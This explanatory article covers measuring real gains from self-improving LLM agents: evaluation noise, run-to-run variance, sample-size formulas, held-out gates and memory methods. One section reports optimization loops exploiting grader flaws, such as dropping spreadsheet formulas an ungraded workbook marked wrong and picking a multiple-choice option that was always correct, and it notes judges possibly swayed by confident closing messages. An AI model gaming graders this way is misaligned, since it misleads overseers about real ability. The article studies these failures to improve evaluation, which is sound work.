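Suppose a developer tests the same prompt twice on the same tasks and gets 70%, then 74%. The difference is *evaluation noise*, which arises because the agent acts slightly differently on each attempt. Now suppose the developer runs the whole learning process twice and tests both finished prompts many times. If one averages 70% and the other 76%, the second prompt really is better, although the same method produced both.

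The standard deviation of the evaluation noise is σ, and the standard deviation of true quality between learning runs is τ. A score from one learning run, tested once, contains both kinds of luck, and its variance is

$$\sigma^2 + \tau^2$$

The researchers repeated each method at least eight times per model and benchmark, and tested every result 8 or 16 times, to separate evaluation noise from differences between learning runs. Evaluation noise ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points, and differences between learning runs ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. With both sources combined, a typical single score had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

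The reported differences between methods are about as large. Across 171 results from nine papers, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. No result included a margin of error, and only six were averages over several learning runs.

### How many learning runs does a comparison need?

If the true gap between two methods is Δ, the number of learning runs needed per method is

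$$N \ge \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,(\tau^2+\sigma^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

The two *z* values set how sure the developer wants to be. For a 5% risk of seeing a difference between equal methods and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, they are 1.96 and 0.84. On Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, the combined standard deviation is 4.1 points. A true gap of 3.4 points then requires

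$$N \ge \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times 4.1^2}{3.4^2} \approx 22.8$$

or 23 learning runs per method. Smaller gaps quickly become impractical, and a gap of 1.2 points would take about 180.

Testing each result *M* times replaces σ² with σ²/*M* but leaves τ² unchanged. The table shows how much this helps for a gap of 3.4 points. The last column gives the chance of picking the best of four methods when each method has one learning run, tested once. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

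| Benchmark | Learning runs needed, one test each | Learning runs needed, many tests each | Single comparison picks the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA (questions about government documents) | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

On Terminal-Bench, most of the variation comes from testing, so repeating the tests is nearly enough to tell whether a gain is real. On ALFWorld, the learning runs differ more, and a developer needs nine of them no matter how carefully each one is tested.

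The 33% for Terminal-Bench is less serious than it looks, because most of the scores were close. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three of the four methods averaged 71.9%, 72.7% and 73.5%, and the unchanged agent averaged 72.4%. Picking the wrong method would lower the score very little, but if a paper declared one method the best, that result would mostly be due to luck.

### Better scores without a better agent

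Most learning methods also use noisy scores to decide which changes to keep. *The Resolution Hypothesis* tests these decisions only on Terminal-Bench, so it is unclear how far its results apply elsewhere.

The first experiment tested whether a model can write useful changes at all. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 100 skills from traces of ten tasks, and the agent attempted ten other tasks 16 times with each skill. The average success rate was 49.2%. Choosing the best skill for each task raised the estimate to 61.8%, but even among 100 equally good skills, the best would score above average by luck. The same calculation on simulated skills of equal quality gave 58.4%. The real benefit is the difference of about 3.4 points, so useful skills exist but their advantage is small.

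The paper also cites one skill that scored 57.5% across all ten tasks, eight points above the average. This is weak evidence because a score from 160 runs can have a standard error of up to four points, so the best score among 100 equally good skills could easily be eight points above average by chance.

Next, the researchers tested whether common selection methods can identify the better of two skills. For each of 11 tasks, they gave the selector one or two runs with each skill and used the remaining runs to estimate each skill's true quality. Choosing by the result of a single run picked the better skill 49.7% of the time. Judges that read the traces picked it 45% to 49% of the time, no better than chance. This test is harsher than most real loops, because one pass or fail on one task contains very little information and a loop usually adds up the results of many tasks.

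Real learning runs with GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, a simplified version of SkillOpt, provide more convincing evidence. These methods chose changes using 18 validation tasks with one attempt at each, so a single lucky success added 5.6 points. The agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points on the scores from inside the loop. When the researchers retested every version with eight attempts per task, the changes were between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The gains disappeared because the loop had kept versions that were lucky when it tested them, not because the retest was harder, since it used the same 18 tasks.

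A skill that scores well by luck can also block better ones. If an ordinary skill happens to score 80%, the loop will reject a better skill that scores 70%. Averaging 16 attempts per task before each decision raised SkillOpt-Lite's final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%, on average over 16 learning runs. This supports the paper's main claim that noisy selection holds these methods back, though each validation required 16 times as many attempts.

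### Large gains that came from the grading

Some published gains are 10 to 40 points, far too large to be luck. The researchers examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks, not including Terminal-Bench. For most of these, they identified the instruction that seemed most responsible and added only that sentence to the original prompt. In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark where the gain was above three points, the added sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

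The SpreadsheetBench grader didn't recalculate workbooks, so it read every formula as an empty cell and marked correct work as failed. The methods therefore learned to stop using formulas. With GPT-5.4 nano, the original prompt scored 33.5% and the full learned text scored 64.6%. The original prompt scored 62.5% with one added sentence telling the agent to write calculated values into cells instead of formulas.

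On LiveMathematicianBench, 85 multiple-choice questions include an option stating that one of the other answers is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option was the correct answer every time, so an agent could learn to choose it without reading the mathematics.

After the researchers repaired the grading, for example by recalculating the workbooks or comparing answers by meaning, the median gain from the same learned texts fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, GPT-5.4 nano had apparently improved from 32.0% to 87.3%, but with repaired grading the original prompt already scored 85.8%.

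Some gains were real. GEPA improved HotpotQA scores by 5.5 to 7.6 points because the agent found more of the relevant articles. The researchers found no shortcut on four benchmarks, including HoVer, a fact-checking task where better searches added 8 to 13 points.

A gain can be real even when a single sentence of instruction recovers it. PUPA tests whether an agent keeps a user's private details out of requests to an outside model. The sentence that recovered the gain told the agent to replace those details with placeholders, which is what the agent should do. The drop after the repairs is therefore much stronger evidence of false gains than the 90% figure.

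### Two memory methods and the order of tasks

In a Salesforce study from August 2026, Ye and colleagues repeated learning runs with two methods for web agents. Agent Workflow Memory writes step-by-step procedures from successful runs, such as how to find a customer's orders, and gives the agent the whole list in later tasks. ReasoningBank, described above, also learns from failures and gives the agent only the most relevant lessons.

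Both methods had three learning runs on each of 12 groups of tasks. Across these 24 combinations of method and task group, results varied more than those of an agent without memory in 17, less in five and equally in two. On the GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. This is plausible because a chance event early in a run changes the lessons, which then affect every later task.

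Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, so the individual cases are weak evidence. Both methods are also compared against the same runs without memory. The overall tendency is still fairly convincing, and it agrees with the differences between learning runs in *The Resolution Hypothesis*.

With WebArena's usual task order, ReasoningBank averaged 1.5 points more than the agent without memory, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it averaged 4.5 points less. On several of the websites, the usual order starts with easy tasks, whereas real users don't sort their requests by difficulty. On those sites, the agent without memory solves about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after task 150. Lessons from easy tasks may be sounder, which would give the agent with memory a better start.

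The loss was not universal. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images, shuffling hurt Agent Workflow Memory but had less effect on ReasoningBank.

The strength of the original agent also matters, because a method that helps a weak agent may add little to a stronger one. In its original tests, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on a subset of WebArena from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues' agent, which used GPT-5-mini and a better harness, scored 55.3% on that subset without any memory.

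### Does a held-out gate make learning safe?

A *gate* accepts a change only if the agent scores better with it on a separate set of tasks. Papers often call this a held-out gate, although its tasks help decide which changes are kept.

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, a method in which a model rewrites an agent's strategy, skills and procedures each round. Under a strict gate, RSEA saves a new version as its best only if it beats the best gate score so far, and it returns the original agent if no version beats it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this makes learning safe, and report a 33-point drop on ALFWorld when they removed the gate.

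The 33-point drop is the difference between the learned version's score without the gate on the tasks used to choose it (100%) and its score on the test tasks (66.7%). With the gate, the test score was 67.3%, and the original agent scored 63.6%. Without the gate, the score used for selection therefore greatly overstated the agent's performance, but the test score was only 0.6 points lower and still above the original agent's.

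The results on WebShop, a simulated online shop, are better evidence for the gate. RSEA rejected every new version there and kept the original agent, while Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method without a gate, lowered the average score from 0.43 to 0.14. The missing gate may not explain the whole drop, because the methods also differ in other ways, such as Dynamic Cheatsheet's continual rewriting of its notes as it works through the tasks.

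The results on τ-bench's retail tasks show why the safety claim is weak. The gate score rose from 20% to 36%, but the learned version scored 40.0% on the 60 test tasks, compared with 41.7% for the original agent. The difference is only one task, so it isn't evidence of harm. However, the test showed no benefit either, and with 60 tasks it would often miss a real loss of ten points.

The gate guarantees only that the chosen version scored at least as well as the original on the gate tasks. Suppose a change lowers an agent's true success rate from 50% to 45%, and the gate has 20 tasks with one attempt at each. The worse version would outscore the original about a third of the time. With 16 attempts per task, this would fall to about a tenth of the time. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a small gate gives no guarantee on other tasks.

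Trying many changes makes the problem worse. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how much the best of *k* useless changes will seem to gain on *n* tasks:

$$\text{lucky gain} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new score and the old one. In their test of SkillOpt with DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA, *s* was 32.3 points, the gate had 100 tasks, and SkillOpt made 20 attempts to pass it. The formula gives a lucky gain of about 7.9 points, and a simulation gave about 6. SkillOpt accepted one edit that gained only 0.8 points on the gate, and the score on 500 held-out questions fell by 6.2 points.

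A large gain in the gate score can fail to carry over to held-out data. With Qwen3.8-27B, one accepted edit raised the gate score from 0.620 to 0.776, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points.

GEPA did better on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. With DeepSeek, it gained 6.0 points on its 100 validation tasks, of which luck would explain about 3.4. Held-out accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. With Qwen, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4%. Gates can therefore work when the improvement is large and the answers are easy to check.

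*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of gate error in simulated trading tasks. It compared an open system with one that had to show an improvement and avoid losses on earlier cases. After each decision, the study tested all the candidate skills on new episodes.

| | Open | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
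| Validation agreed with the held-out result | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The gate halved the number of harmful updates but also rejected many good ones. It was no better at predicting held-out results, and it reduced harm mainly by accepting fewer updates. Held-out scores still rose with the gate, most clearly in unfamiliar market conditions, so accepting fewer updates was worth the missed improvements here.

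Lin and colleagues also tested what happens to earlier abilities. SkillOpt has a gate, but a gate can't prevent losses on tasks it doesn't include. On familiar kinds of episode, SkillOpt did better than an agent without learning, but it did worse on unfamiliar ones. After it learned other tasks, it also lost more of what it had learned first.

Developers should therefore use a gate but shouldn't treat a passing score as proof of safety. They can make the gate more reliable by using more tasks, repeating each one, and including older tasks the agent must still be able to do.

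### Agents that kept improving

*Agent Plasticity* contains the strongest evidence that agents can make large, lasting gains without changes to their weights. In its main experiment, each model played against a weakened version of the chess program Stockfish. After every 16 training games, the model revised the programs, strategies and notes it would have in later games. It then played 12 held-out games that it couldn't learn from.

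Claude Fable 5's held-out score rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 25.0% to 66.4%, where the later scores are averages over the last five of 20 rounds. A score from 12 games can have a standard error of about 14 points, but these gains are 36 and 41 points, and the later averages cover 60 games. Luck is unlikely to explain the gains, even though each model had only one learning run per setting.

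The saved programs help explain the gains. Claude Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine and fixed faults that had hurt its results. For example, after failing to win from several winning positions, it changed how the engine handled repeated positions, which can lead to a draw. The result of a chess game is also a much more reliable label than a judge's verdict. *The Resolution Hypothesis* predicts that learning will work under these conditions, where improvements are large and labels are clear, so the two papers are compatible.

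Other models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from almost zero to 36.9%, but several models stayed level and a few declined. GPT-5.6 Luna did not use its saved material in about 98% of the chess decisions where some of it was relevant. Results also depended on the game. In NetHack, a long dungeon game, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to 6,000, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from about 570 to 420. In chess, gains were generally smaller against stronger opponents.

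Updates in these experiments had to be valid and able to run, but they did not have to pass a test of playing strength. In Go, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially until a faulty tool in the final round caused a sharp drop. Such a test would probably have led to that update being rejected.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of experience from that of extra thinking time. A model with the same time to write programs but no games to study might have built a similar chess engine. Held-out games against the same opponent are also a narrower test than a new kind of task.

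### Repairing a failure and learning from it

Developers often check a fix by rerunning the failed task. But some failures disappear on a retry without any fix, which Microsoft's replay test above accounts for, and a fix that does work on the failed task may not help on others.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested this with ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness, which turns lessons into general and task-specific guidance. They chose tasks that each model had failed three times in a row and let the methods learn only from further failures. The agents weren't told the correct answers or that the runs had failed.

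After learning from a failure, the agents solved some of the failed tasks on a retry. On held-out tasks, most of their scores rose only slightly or fell. Extending the learning to 800 household tasks didn't produce a sustained improvement.

Many of the lessons were wrong. The researchers reviewed the updates that Qwen3.5-27B made with ReasoningBank on the household tasks and found that 46.5% gave the wrong cause for the failure and 41.3% described an action that had contributed to it as good. GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer such mistakes with Evo-Harness.

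Zhao and colleagues then kept only the lessons that people had checked and found correct. This helped the agents repair slightly more failed tasks in all five settings, but in four of them held-out performance was no better than with no lessons. Wrong lessons are therefore only part of the problem. A correct note that one calendar puts the day first would help an agent rebook the York train, but not handle an unrelated refund.

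Giving the agent the official verdicts brought only limited improvement on held-out tasks. Learning from successful runs helped much more, perhaps because they contain whole procedures that work. But those runs came from tasks the agent had already solved three times in a row, so the comparison mixes the effect of success with the effect of easier tasks.

### A test that can detect a real improvement

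The following design would avoid most of these problems:

1. Freeze the original agent, including its model version, instructions, tools and harness. Test it as often as the new versions.
2. Audit the grading before learning starts, and have people read a sample of both passes and failures.
3. Divide the tasks into three sets, for learning, for choosing between changes and for the final test. Keep near-duplicates in the same set.
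4. Run the whole learning process several times, with the tasks in a different random order each time.
5. When all the choices are final, test every finished version several times on the untouched tasks. Report the average, the spread and the worst result as well as the best.

A small trial can provide the numbers for planning. Suppose it finds evaluation noise of 3.5 points and a standard deviation of 2 points between learning runs. To detect a 3.4-point gap between two learning methods, a developer would need 23 learning runs per method with one test each. With eight tests each, eight learning runs per method are enough:

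$$\frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times (2^2 + 3.5^2/8)}{3.4^2} \approx 7.5$$

A developer who only wants to know whether one finished prompt is better doesn't need to repeat the learning. τ then drops out of the formula, and testing the old and new prompts 17 times each would be enough to detect the same gap.

Repeated runs can't make up for a small set of tasks. Suppose a new prompt reliably fixes six of 50 test tasks and breaks three. The success rate on those tasks rises by six percentage points, but if the tasks are a random sample of the agent's work, the standard error of the gain is also about six points. More runs of the same 50 tasks won't reduce that error, so the developer needs more tasks.

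A large gain also justifies finding the prompt sentence responsible and testing it alone. If that sentence only changes the answer's format, the next step is to check the grader again.

Counts of particular behaviours can show what has changed. *The Resolution Hypothesis* measured how often an agent's checks returned errors that the agent could see. This measure had 13 to 57 times less noise variance than the pass/fail result. An agent that checks its work better doesn't necessarily solve more tasks, so such counts can help explain the pass/fail result but can't replace it.

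The last step is a live A/B test of the old and new versions, like Cursor's test of Composer. To detect a rise in success from 80% to 82% at the same 5% significance level and 80% power, a developer needs about 6,000 runs per version if every label is correct. If the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful runs, the measured difference shrinks to 1.7 points, and the developer needs about 9,000 runs per version.

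Even that calculation assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes with both versions. If the new version's more confident closing messages lead the judge to pass more of its failures, extra runs will only make the wrong answer look more certain. People should therefore grade a random sample of runs from each version without knowing which version produced each run. The sample should include runs that the judge passed, and abandoned tasks should count as failures.
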